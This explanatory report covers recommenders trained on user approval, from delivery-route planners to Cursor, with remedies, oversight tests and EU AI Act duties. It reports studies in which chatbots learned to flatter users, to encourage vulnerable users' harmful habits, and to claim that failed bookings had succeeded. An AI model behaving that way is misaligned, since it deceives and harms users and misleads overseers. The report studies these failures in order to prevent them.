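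Some faults also appear too late to affect the training. Composer usually gets a user's response within an hour, but badly organised code may cause trouble only months later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checks rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. The researchers found that these problems slowed later work.

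The projects adopted Cursor before it released the Tab and Composer models described here, so the study can't show that training on acceptances caused the decline. It does show that programmers can keep using a tool whose problems build up unnoticed. Bad code can stay in a project for months, so even Composer's measure of surviving edits can miss these problems.

### When users like the worse version

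Sometimes users see the behaviour and reward it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot partly on "Love" reactions, hearts users can attach to a message, alongside helpfulness and safety. They varied the weight given to these reactions and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users. A separate model trained on experts' preferences produced the helpfulness score in the table.

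| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. The most heavily trained version therefore said goodbye when nobody was leaving, sometimes several times in a row. It also received the most hearts, so users' reactions did not reveal the problem. Han and colleagues found it by reading the conversations.

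OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. But OpenAI didn't measure the effect of the ratings separately, and the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations.

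Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy, and users in A/B tests seemed to like the new version, so the company went ahead. The A/B tests measured users' preferences and usage patterns, along with the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training. A test that relies on the same kind of approval as the training is likely to miss the same faults.

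OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, decided by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. This gives some support to Cursor's argument, because wide use exposed within days a problem the smaller trial had missed. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, while a depot with one planner has nobody else to notice that its recommender has become too agreeable. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI post, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

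### Finding the easiest person to please

An average can also hide behaviour that affects only a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained language models with KTO, which learns from single acceptances and rejections. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings.

In one setting, users discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot that acted as a therapist. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but some gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the chatbot learned to encourage them and treat everyone else properly, because this got better ratings overall than treating everyone the same way. The model could use background information about each user to tell the two groups apart,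 and the result held even when that information didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

In another setting, the chatbot's tool for booking tickets always failed. The user couldn't see this and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned an error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the false claims stopped, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Mixing in ordinary safety training had little effect on the harmful behaviour, although it improved the models' scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language.

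These users were simulated, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. The models were also fairly small, with at most 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter if even a small minority of real users would reward bad behaviour.

If a recommender uses planners' identities, it could learn which planner approves almost anything and send her the plans that others would reject. This could happen even with a route solver that only ranks plans, though it has fewer ways to influence people than a chatbot does. If a haulage firm has 50 planners and she handles 2% of its plans, a manager who inspects 30 plans at random has a 55% chance of seeing none of hers.

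### The suppliers' case for adherence

Companies that sell planning software often call the acceptance rate "adherence" and treat it as a sign of quality. Afresh's *The adherence gap* makes this case for software that recommends how much fresh food a grocery store should order. Afresh is promoting its own product, but planners use that product directly, and part of the argument is persuasive.

Afresh gives the example of a produce manager who orders six cases of strawberries when the software recommends 14. She knows the back room holds nine cases, not the four on the screen, and that they arrived soft. She also knows a special offer raised last week's sales and Thursday's truck is often late. Her override is a sign of bad data, and a supplier that treats it as disobedience will miss four errors. Afresh adds that adherence responds at once to software changes, whereas waste and sales take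 longer and also depend on the weather and competitors. It advises grocers to ask suppliers for adherence across all live departments, not just pilot stores.

Overrides can reveal errors of this kind. But Afresh claims that adherence is almost entirely within the system's control, and evidence from other settings contradicts this. The Shannon controllers accepted far more suggestions when traffic was busy than when it was quiet, and Zara's franchise managers accepted more prices after the company changed what the screen showed beside each price.

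Adherence also becomes less informative once a supplier trains on it or uses it to sell the software. Software can raise adherence by proposing whatever the manager usually orders, or by making no recommendation for difficult items. Afresh reports average adherence of 94% across more than 12,700 departments, and for one chain it also reports that 95% of items had a recommendation. It doesn't report waste or sales for any of these departments, so the 94% could mean that the recommendations were good, that they matched what managers usually order, or that managers had stopped checking them.

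## What changes to logging and training reduce these errors?

A grocery chain could find out why its acceptance rate is 94% if its software recorded more than acceptances. It could also change how it trains the recommender on those records. Each of the remedies below targets a particular error. The evidence for them comes from simulations, language models and related systems, and none of the experiments described here used working planners' choices.

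### A fuller log

Besides the details the firm needs to interpret Tuesday's override, the log should record the propensity, the probability with which the system showed a given option. The training program needs it to correct for the recommender's own influence on the data. The recommender has to save the propensity when it makes the proposal, because after the next retraining the same situation would produce a different probability.

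The depot should also record the plan the drivers actually followed. If the planner accepts a plan at seven and a supervisor swaps two vans at nine, the depot should attribute that evening's lateness to the changed plan.

Display order is easy to correct for if the software sometimes shuffles the list. Suppose it shuffles two equally good plans and the planner picks the upper one 60% of the time. The top position then adds ln(60/40), or about 0.41, to a plan's estimated reward, and the program can subtract that amount from whichever plan was on top. Response time is harder to use. A four-second approval may mean that the planner didn't look, but the Shannon controllers also answered faster when a suggestion was their own solution, so response times are better for choosing which entries to review than for deciding which to discard.

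*ODIN* (Vaidya, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2025) uses the options that people pass over. It turns plain-language questions into database queries. If a database has one column for gross sales and another for net sales, a question about total sales is ambiguous, so the software shows several queries and the user picks one. The software then writes a hint, such as that this user means gross sales by "total sales", and applies it to later questions. At a depot, a hint might be that the planner serves the bakery before the school. A manager could read and dispute that hint more easily than a weight of 1.39.

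On a benchmark of ambiguous questions, ODIN's lists were at most half as long as other methods' lists and contained the right query 1.5 to 2 times as often. But each question had only one right query, unlike a day's deliveries, which can rarely be planned in only one right way.

### Showing some plans at random

The simplest remedy for exposure bias is to let chance decide which plan the recommender proposes on a small share of mornings.

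At the depot where type Y plans fell behind after two acceptances in five tries, the planner would accept Y 70% of the time and X only 60%. If the recommender proposed Y on one morning in ten, it would have 25 more responses to Y after a year. On average, 17 or 18 of them would be acceptances, which would raise Y's recorded acceptance rate to 65% and put it ahead of X. Once the recommender has settled on Y, proposing X on 25 mornings a year would add only two or three rejections, compared with about 25 a year if it had stayed with X.

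The random draw should include only plans that pass every rule and cost nearly the same. *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs* (Lombardi and Pfenninger, 2024) shows how to find such plans for a national energy system. The program starts from the cheapest design that meets all the physical constraints. It then searches repeatedly for designs that differ from those already found, keeping the cost within 10% of the minimum. For Portugal, it produced 260 designs.

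A depot would want a smaller allowance. At the company that used Learn-n-Route, a 10% allowance would admit routes over 20 km longer than the planners' own, while a 2% allowance would exclude the planners' own routes, which would exceed the limit by about 9 km.

In the second stage of Lombardi and Pfenninger's method, people pick their favourite designs. If a favourite has over 15% more or less of something than the average design, such as offshore wind power, the program searches for more designs with that feature. The researchers tested this with invented preferences, and the program found more designs that matched them. The method works without people's reasons for liking a design, so at a depot the second stage would also produce more plans that suit the planner's habits.

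Software can also choose its experiments deliberately. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) describes a method that shows the user the best solution under the current weights and a good solution that differs from it as much as possible. The user picks one or states no preference. A depot that makes only one decision a day might learn faster this way than from random experiments. But the current weights determine both plans, so every propensity is 1 or 0, which rules out the correction described next.

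### Inverse propensity weighting

Suppose the recommender has proposed X on 900 mornings and Y on 100. The planner accepted X 540 times and Y 70 times. A program that adds up acceptances will favour X, mostly because the planner saw it more often.

Inverse propensity weighting divides each acceptance by the probability that the software would show that plan. Each acceptance of X counts as 1/0.9, or 1.11, and each acceptance of Y counts as 1/0.1, or 10. Dividing the totals by the 1,000 mornings gives

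X: (540 / 0.9) / 1,000 = 0.6

Y: (70 / 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.7

These figures estimate how often the planner would accept each type if the software proposed it every morning. Dividing acceptances by proposals gives the same answer here because the propensities never changed. The weighting matters when the propensities vary. Suppose the recommender proposes Y on half of quiet mornings but only a tenth of busy ones, and the planner accepts more of everything when she is busy.

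| | Quiet mornings (500) | Busy mornings (500) | Simple acceptance rate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 125 of 250 accepted | 315 of 450 accepted | 62.9% | 0.6 |
| Y | 150 of 250 accepted | 40 of 50 accepted | 63.3% | 0.7 |

She prefers Y by ten points on both kinds of morning. The simple rates are almost equal because the recommender showed X more often when she was in a hurry, but weighting recovers the ten-point difference.

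The method becomes unreliable when propensities are small. If Y's propensity had been only 1%, each acceptance would count as 100. Over 1,000 mornings, seven acceptances in ten proposals would still give an estimate of 0.7, but eight would give 0.8, and 11 acceptances in 14 proposals would give an impossible 1.1. The standard error over the same period is about 0.08 at a propensity of 10% and 0.26 at 1%. Analysts often cap the weights, which reduces the variance but adds some bias. If the propensity is zero, there are no acceptances to weight.

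A small depot may not have enough mornings in any case. With Y on one morning in ten, it would need about 1,900 mornings, or more than seven years, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.6 and 0.7. A firm with 50 similar depots could collect that many in about two months.

### Asking for reasons

Weighting corrects for what the planner saw, but it can't show why she rejected an option. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on reasons as well as choices. They used their method, DROPJ, to teach a simulated car to drive around a track. A person watched pairs of short clips and said whether each was safe, meaning the car stayed off the grass. If only one was safe, the program recorded a preference for it with a label of 1. If both were safe, the person chose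 the better one for any other reason, such as speed, and the label was 0.75.

The label μ enters the training loss like this, where *p* is the model's probability that the person prefers the chosen clip:

loss = −μ ln *p* − (1 − μ) ln(1 − *p*)

The loss is smallest when *p* equals μ, so training with a label of 0.75 moves the reward gap toward ln 3, or 1.10, while training with a label of 1 widens the gap as far as the model allows. Preferences based on safety end up influencing the reward function more than the others.

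After 500 comparisons, the car trained on preferences with reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences alone. It also made less progress along the track than one of them, partly because it slowed down for bends. Giving reasons took little extra time, with each comparison taking 7.9 seconds instead of 7.4.

Kazantzidis and colleagues then corrupted some of the answers. The car still drove well when 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips were wrong, but it failed when more than 15% of the answers about pairs with an unsafe clip were wrong. A second person also labelled the clips. Among the pairs both people answered, they disagreed on only 2% of those with an unsafe clip and 23% of the others.

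Unlike those two people, the depot planner might have something to hide. If she gives "road closed" as the reason for all 12 of her bakery overrides, including the eight she made only to avoid an argument, the extra weight makes the error worse. The depot should therefore offer reasons it can check, and compare "road closed" with the market dates.

Kazantzidis and colleagues also tried asking for a second look when an answer differed from what several trained models predicted, which caught obvious mistakes in a preliminary test. A depot could save the planner's time by asking for reasons only after surprising overrides, but she might take the question as pressure to agree with the software.

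### Adding outcomes to the reward

Gu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *CoWeaver*, describe a recommender that matches researchers with collaborators and combines the user's reaction with later results:

R = (r_fb + λ₁ r_eff + λ₂ r_qual) / (1 + λ₁ + λ₂)

Here r_fb is the immediate reaction (accept, skip or reject), r_eff measures how efficient the interaction was, and r_qual reflects whether the work got done and how the user rated it. The two λs set the weights on efficiency and quality. A depot would do better to base r_qual on measured lateness, since a rating is another form of approval.

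Suppose the planner immediately accepts an afternoon delivery of flour to the bakery, and it arrives late, so the three terms are 1, 1 and 0. She accepts a morning delivery only after some changes, and it arrives on time, so the terms are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. With both λs at 0.5, the afternoon delivery scores 0.75 and the morning one 0.63. Raising λ₂ to 2 changes the scores to 0.43 and 0.79. The morning delivery scores higher once λ₂ exceeds 0.75, so whoever sets λ₂ decides which delivery the software learns to propose.

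Gu and colleagues tested their system on 20 invented tasks, generally with error-free information about what each candidate could do. Those tests don't show whether the composite reward works better than a reward based on acceptance alone.

Outcomes also arrive late. Suppose 10% of delivery plans eventually lead to a complaint, but only a third of the complaints arrive within ten days. If the program counts every plan without a complaint so far as a success, a type of plan that the depot introduced last week will seem to draw complaints about 3% of the time, compared with 10% for older types. The program should compare plans at the same age, or wait until most complaints have had time to arrive.

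A rejected plan has no outcome, and no number is a good substitute. Entering zero counts the rejection against the plan twice. Entering the forecast repeats the software's mistake about market days. Leaving rejected plans out is safer, but the outcome data then cover only plans that the planner expected to work. The depot could widen the range of plans covered a little by asking her to mark every plan she would be willing to run and choosing one at random, but it still wouldn't learn how the plans she refused would have turned out.

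### Rules that training cannot change

If the recommender treats a breach of drivers' legal hours as one more feature, other features can outweigh it. With a penalty of 5 for a breach and 1.39 for each late hour, the recommender will propose breaking the law whenever that saves more than 3.6 late hours. Training lowers the penalty for a breach each time the planner squeezes in an extra stop.

High weights don't remove this problem. In a harder version of the driving task, Kazantzidis and colleagues added potholes and labeled them 0.95, compared with 1 for grass. The car then almost never left the road, but it hit more potholes.

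Safety and legal rules should therefore stay outside the reward function. CoWeaver multiplies each candidate's score by a separate term that enforces the hard constraints, so no amount of user approval can offset a breach. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) also keeps constraints separate from learned preferences, for problems such as scheduling and routing. The solver's constraints determine which plans are possible, and the program uses pairwise choices only to learn how to rank those plans.

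The drawback of fixed rules is that a bad one stays in force until somebody changes it. For example, Zalando's fixed limits on price changes may have ruled out some profitable prices. A firm can log the plans that each rule blocked and have a person review them, without letting the training program relax the rule.

### Pooling planners

A new planner who picks the punctual plan 18 times out of 20 seems to put a weight of ln 9, or 2.20, on a late hour. The standard error is 0.75, so this could easily be luck. Suppose the firm's other planners average 1.39, and their true weights typically differ from that average by 0.4. The program can combine the two figures, giving each a weight of one over its squared uncertainty:

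(1.39 / 0.4² + 2.20 / 0.75²) / (1 / 0.4² + 1 / 0.75²) ≈ 1.57

Her own choices supply about 22% of this estimate. If she keeps choosing the punctual plan nine times out of ten, that share rises to 74% after 200 choices, and the estimate rises to 1.99. CoWeaver uses the same arithmetic to update its estimate of a collaborator's ability from a starting assumption.

Pooling stops a few odd choices from dominating a new planner's model, but it can also underweight what she knows about her own depot. If her depot serves hospitals and the others serve garden centres, she has good reason to care more about lateness, but for months the program's estimate of how much she cares will be too close to the other planners' average. Estimating how much planners differ also requires several planners, so a firm with one depot can't do it.

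### Discounting old choices

When a firm signs a contract with penalties for lateness, its old choices become misleading. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt DPO to this situation by multiplying each pair's loss by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where *T* is the current time step, *t* is the step at which the person made the choice, and γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.95 and each step is a working day, a choice from nearly three weeks ago counts half as much as yesterday's.

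Son and colleagues tested discounting on a language model with seven billion parameters. They spread pairs of answers over 100 time steps and, partway through, changed which answer was preferred. When the change came late and affected most of the pairs, discounting beat ordinary DPO by as much as 20% at predicting the newest preferences. In another test, opinions moved gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Accuracy was above 60% with discounting and about 55% without it. When preferences stayed the same, the two methods did equally well.

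In all these tests, the researchers imposed the change, and the model had no influence on the data. Discounting does harm when the recommender caused the change. Suppose a depot has 250 choices from before it installed the recommender and 60 from afterwards. If all the choices count equally, 81% of the weight falls on those that the recommender couldn't have influenced. With γ at 0.95, only 5% does. If the planner has begun to approve late plans because she keeps seeing them, the recommender will treat this as her new goal and discard most of the evidence of what she wanted before.

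Son and colleagues prioritize present preferences, which makes sense after a new contract but not after a year of drift. A firm can limit the damage by discounting old choices only when it can name the event that changed its goals, and only for the weights that event affected. For example, the lateness penalty may be out of date while the old choices still contain useful information about roads.

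### Limiting each update

A developer can also penalise the recommender for moving away from a reference model, as DPO does with its setting β. Suppose the reference model proposes X and Y equally often, and their acceptance records are 60% and 40% because of Y's unlucky start. If the reward is the acceptance record, the best trade-off between reward and penalty gives

π(X) / π(Y) = e^((0.6 − 0.4)/β)

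With β at 0.1, this ratio is 7.4, so the recommender proposes Y 12% of the time, or about 30 mornings a year. The limit therefore also provides some exploration, which gives Y's record a chance to recover.

This protection depends on keeping the reference model fixed. If the firm replaces it with the latest model every month, and Y's record hasn't yet recovered, the ratio grows by a factor of 7.4 each time. Y falls to 1.8% of proposals in the second month and 0.25% in the third. A route solver's weights can drift in the same way, since a cap of 10% a month on changes to each weight still allows it to triple in a year.

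A fixed reference slows the response to real changes as well as to drift, so somebody has to decide when to replace it.

### Where the remedies conflict

Discounting works against most of the other changes. With γ at 0.95, the entire log carries as much weight as 20 fresh choices. If one morning in ten is a trial of Y, everything the depot has learned about Y carries the weight of two fresh proposals. A complaint that arrives after 30 working days applies to a choice that has lost almost 80% of its weight. A fixed reference model also pulls the recommender back towards the preferences that discounting is meant to replace.

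Asking for reasons makes rejections more informative but may make acceptances less informative. The online workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment let more errors through when corrections took more effort, and a planner might similarly accept a poor plan to avoid filling in a form. Removing conflict pairs from the training data would also discard any reasons the planner gave for them.

Even a combination that avoided these conflicts would still need a standard for judging the planner's choices. If she accepts afternoon deliveries 70% of the time because she wants to avoid an argument, inverse propensity weighting will correctly estimate her acceptance rate as 0.7. Pooling her choices with her colleagues' won't change much if they avoid the same argument. Adding outcomes helps more, but somebody must first decide which outcomes matter and how much lateness to accept for a driver's comfort.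 The choice log can't supply that standard because the log is what the firm needs to check. The standard has to come from people who can judge a day's deliveries without knowing which plans the software proposed or the planner approved.

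## Who should check the loop, with which tests, and what does the law require?

The depot planner is probably not the best person to check the recommender, even though she reads every plan it proposes. The recommender learns from her choices, including her mistakes, and she is unlikely to notice a mistake she makes herself.

Suppose the recommender proposes a bad plan on 10% of mornings. Half of the bad plans have faults that the planner can see, such as a van with too many stops, and she replaces 80% of these with good plans. The other half don't account for Friday's school traffic, which she overlooks too. She accepts 96% of all proposals, and the depot runs a bad plan on 6% of mornings. Training on her rejections eventually removes the faults she can see. She then accepts every proposal, but the depot still runs a bad plan on 5% of mornings. Her responses can't reveal the remaining fault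 because she makes the same mistake as the software.

The planner is still the best person to check today's plan, since she knows about the street market and the driver's medical appointment. But somebody else has to check what the software is learning from her.

### How well people oversee software

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors and argued that people can't do this reliably. He also argued that the policies can do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe. He proposed that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts the algorithm. A haulage firm could likewise test whether its planner catches bad plans before relying on her to do so.

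More recent work gives little reason to relax that standard. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from an AI system they knew was usually, but not always, right. In one, participants became more confident in the system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, though the AI may have prevented other errors.

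According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), overseers are typically either experts in the field or specialists trained to detect AI failures. A depot could use both, because the planner knows the roads but may not know about exposure bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people "in the loop", who approve each decision, from people "over the loop", who set the objectives and review overall performance. (People "on the loop" monitor the system and step in for exceptions.) The depot planner is in the loop, and the depot also needs someone over the loop. A warning on the planner's screen about school traffic would help, but only after somebody else had noticed the problem.

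### Releasing an update

The procedure described here is a reasoned proposal. Developers of other software use several of its steps, but none of the planner studies covered so far tested all of it.

The firm should begin by naming one person who owns the reward function. The owner makes and answers for the decisions that several of the remedies for training errors left open, such as how much weight to give outcomes, or when a new contract makes old choices out of date. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition called tracing, which requires that a system's behaviour can be traced to a person who understood it and could influence it. The owner shouldn't be the planner, or anyone whose bonus depends on the acceptance rate, so at a small depot the boss may be the only candidate.

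Before each update, the developers should tell the owner in plain language what has changed. For example, "the old version would accept one late hour to keep a driver in his usual area, and the new one would accept two" is easier to judge than "the weight on usual areas rose from 1.39 to 2.77". They should also tell the owner which log entries caused the change, which they can find out by retraining without those entries. If the weight falls back when they remove eight bakery overrides, the owner can ask about the bakery.

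When a recommender has no weights that a person can read, its developers can show the owner pairs of plans that the old and new versions rank in opposite orders.

The update also has to pass a test that doesn't depend on the planner's approval. The firm sets aside a few hundred past mornings for this test and never trains on them. Some of these mornings should be from before the recommender arrived, and some should have snow or closed roads. People outside the loop, perhaps a planner from another depot and someone who handles customer complaints, judge plans for these mornings as good or bad. They use criteria that the owner wrote down beforehand, such as no delivery more than half an hour late. They see the day's actual journey times, road closures and absences, but not who or what made each plan.

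This works best for plans the depot ran. If a new version of the software proposes a different plan for an old morning, the judges can only estimate how it would have gone, because nobody drove it. Their estimate is still better than the software's forecast from that morning, since they know how the traffic turned out. Judges from the same firm may share some of the planner's habits, so the firm should sometimes bring in a customer or an outside planner.

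The test set becomes less reliable with use, because each time developers choose between versions by their scores on the same mornings, they favour versions that happen to suit those mornings. The firm can reserve a third of the set for a yearly check that nobody uses to choose between versions. It also needs to add new mornings as customers and roads change, while keeping the old ones so that it can compare versions years apart.

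The owner should set the pass mark before seeing the results. A version that breaks a legal rule on any morning fails, however good its average. Every other version must perform nearly as well as the current one, or better, with ordinary and difficult mornings scored separately. Cursor and GitHub also test new versions before full release, although they rely partly on users' approval.

Then the firm releases the update in stages. The new version can first run in the background, calculating plans that the planner never sees. This reveals crashes and broken rules at no risk. It can then serve a few depots, or a random share of mornings at one depot, before it serves everyone. Short trials can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one morning in 20, a trial of 20 mornings has a 36% chance of missing it, compared with 5% for a trial of 60 mornings.

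To reverse an update, the firm needs a complete copy of the last approved version, including its settings and rules. It also has to mark the log entries it collected under the faulty version. Otherwise the next version will be trained on the planner's responses to the faulty plans, and some of the fault may return. It is also important to catch faults early, because months of bad plans may change the planner's judgement, and restoring the software won't undo that.

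Finally, the firm needs triggers that stop the software from learning. The recommender can keep proposing plans with its last approved weights while somebody investigates. Sensible triggers include a broken safety rule, a rise in lateness, a weight outside its agreed range, and the arrival of a new planner. NPO, the recommender for data-centre engineers, monitors its own retraining, but its main measure also improves when engineers merely object less, so that measure would be a poor trigger by itself.

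Too many triggers will cause frequent false alarms. If the firm checks eight unrelated measures each week, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will go off in about a third of weeks. Managers would soon start to ignore the alarms. It is better to reserve automatic stops for serious or sustained changes and have the owner review the rest once a month.

### Testing for drift and careless acceptance

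A release test can miss problems that develop slowly or that lie in the planner's behaviour. Five further tests look for these.

| Test | Worrying result | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Compare acceptance with outcomes | Acceptance rises but lateness doesn't fall | Experiments on language models trained for approval |
| Measure the variety of proposals | The software proposes fewer types of plan for the same mornings | Simulations of recommenders for consumers |
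| Repeat old cases | The planner reverses old decisions more often than recent ones | Simulator studies measured consistency; using repeats to detect drift is a proposal |
| Plant bad plans | The planner accepts them | Long use in airport screening, and experiments outside planning |
| Withdraw the advice for a time | The planner's own plans have got worse | A before-and-after study of endoscopists that couldn't establish the cause |

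A rise in acceptance without better outcomes has several possible explanations. The software may have learned the planner's habits, or she may have stopped checking its plans. The software may also have learned to make the plans she would have made anyway, which saves her time and does no harm. Winter weather could also hide a real improvement. If the firm sees this result, it should run the other tests.

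Variety is easy to put into a number. If *p* is the share of proposals of each type, the effective number of types is

1 / (sum of *p*² over all types)

A depot that proposes type X on 60% of mornings and type Y on 40% has an effective number of 1.9. If the shares become 90% and 10%, the number falls to 1.2. A change in the orders could also cause such a fall, so the firm should compare versions of the software on the same frozen mornings. The fall may be justified if the software has learned that Y is worse, but the owner should check how many recent trials of Y support that conclusion.

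To test consistency, the firm can show the planner past cases with the dates and customer names changed, as the air traffic researchers did when they rotated their maps. Her answers don't send out any vans. People reverse some of their decisions even within weeks, so the test needs recent cases for comparison. If she reverses 25% of her decisions from last month and 45% of those from before the recommender arrived, her standards have probably changed, though not necessarily because of the software. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 85 cases from each period, or around eight months at five cases a week.

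Planted errors have a precedent in airport security. X-ray systems with Threat Image Projection occasionally insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag, record whether the screener reports it, and then reveal that it was a test. A depot's software could show a plan with a known fault and reveal the fault as soon as the planner responds. The software must keep the plan from the drivers whatever she answers, and keep her answer out of the training data.

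The faults should vary in difficulty. In Beck and colleagues' experiment with online workers, most people caught simple mistakes but missed errors that broke a definition. A planner who notices a van with 60 stops may therefore still miss a delivery outside a customer's opening hours. The firm should also count how often she rejects good plans, because someone who rejects every plan will catch every fault.

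The results will be imprecise and will probably overstate how well the planner checks. If she catches 16 out of 20 planted faults, her true rate could plausibly be between 58% and 92%. Planting faults also makes them more common, so she may check more carefully than usual. The firm should tell her that it runs such tests, but not when. The tests may also help to reduce automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists helping users to form accurate expectations of a system as a possible remedy, and a planner who learns that she missed a planted fault knows more about her own checking.

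Periods without advice show whether the planner can still make good plans unaided, and they give her practice. The firm should compare her unaided plans with those she made before she had the recommender, not just with her plans on days with advice.

### How many mornings a test needs

A firm may still want to know whether advised plans are better than unaided ones. Suppose 90% of plans are good with advice and 85% without it. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases in each group is about

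n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With 0.90 and 0.85, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 mornings with advice and 680 without, which would take one depot more than five years. If the advice really is that much better, the 680 mornings without it would also produce about 34 more bad plans than they would have with it.

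Fifty depots could collect the data in 27 or 28 working days each. They would need somewhat longer if mornings at the same depot tend to have similar results, because each extra morning then adds less information.

Larger differences take far fewer cases to detect. Telling 90% from 80% takes about 200 cases per group, and telling 90% from 70% takes about 60. So a single depot may be able to detect a serious decline within a few months, but not a slight one.

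It also helps to measure hours of lateness instead of sorting plans into good and bad. If lateness typically varies by an hour and a half from day to day, detecting a difference of half an hour takes about 140 mornings per group.

The release test needs even less data, because both versions plan the same mornings. Suppose the new version turns a good plan into a bad one on 6% of mornings and a bad plan into a good one on 1%. The share of good plans falls by the same five points, but about 220 mornings are enough to detect the drop, since most day-to-day variation affects both versions equally. A small depot should therefore work on the frozen set first.

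### The EU's AI Act

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Articles 14 and 15 are the most relevant to a recommender that learns from its users.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The design must enable those people to understand the system's limits, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system provides recommendations. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* points out that Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system but doesn't require a person to be present. Article 26 separately requires the firm using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

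Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, with some exceptions. It does not generally prohibit the planner who trains a recommender from being its only overseer. The checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) goes further. It covers whether more than one person oversees each case, and whether developers use people's evaluations in updates when these differ from the AI's output. If a firm does only the second, an error shared by the overseer and the AI can go unnoticed.

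According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must prevent biased outputs from affecting the system's later input data, or minimize that risk. They must also take measures against any such feedback loops that remain. This describes exposure bias well, but the Article prescribes no particular test. A developer could reasonably offer random trials, a frozen set of cases and a record of reversed updates as evidence of compliance.

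### Which planning tools are high-risk?

Most of the planning tools covered so far probably fall outside the Act's high-risk class. Its list of high-risk uses doesn't include software that sets clearance prices, orders strawberries or only works out routes for vans.

That changes if the software assigns routes based on how drivers behave. Annex III of the AI Act lists systems that "allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of draft guidelines from the European Commission, gives the example of assigning shifts to the most punctual workers. Trivial decisions, such as when people have lunch, don't count. A depot that gives the difficult routes to the drivers with the fewest late deliveries may have a high-risk system, while one that assigns routes by where the vans are parked probably doesn't.

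The same entry covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so a firm's oversight tools could count as high-risk if they use AI to score planners on their response times and missed test plans. Annex III also includes systems for dispatching emergency services, so a search-and-rescue recommender may be high-risk too, depending on what it is used to decide.

AI used in critical infrastructure is harder to classify. The Act covers AI that serves as a safety component in running, for example, an electricity supply. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, reports that the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude functions that only inform people or optimise performance. The draft appeared in May, before a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI changed the definition of a safety component.

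The European Union's new *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes systems used solely for the non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation and user assistance. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component, even if it is called an optimiser. A tool that schedules routine maintenance may therefore be excluded, while one that advises operators how to relieve overloaded power lines may not be.

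A high-risk tool stays high-risk even if a planner makes the final decision. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare for a listed task, but according to Cuatrecasas, a system that produces a specific recommendation doesn't qualify.

### When the rules apply

The Omnibus postponed Articles 14 and 15 without otherwise changing them. They now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts, from 2 August 2028. The European Union gave delays in preparing technical standards as one reason.

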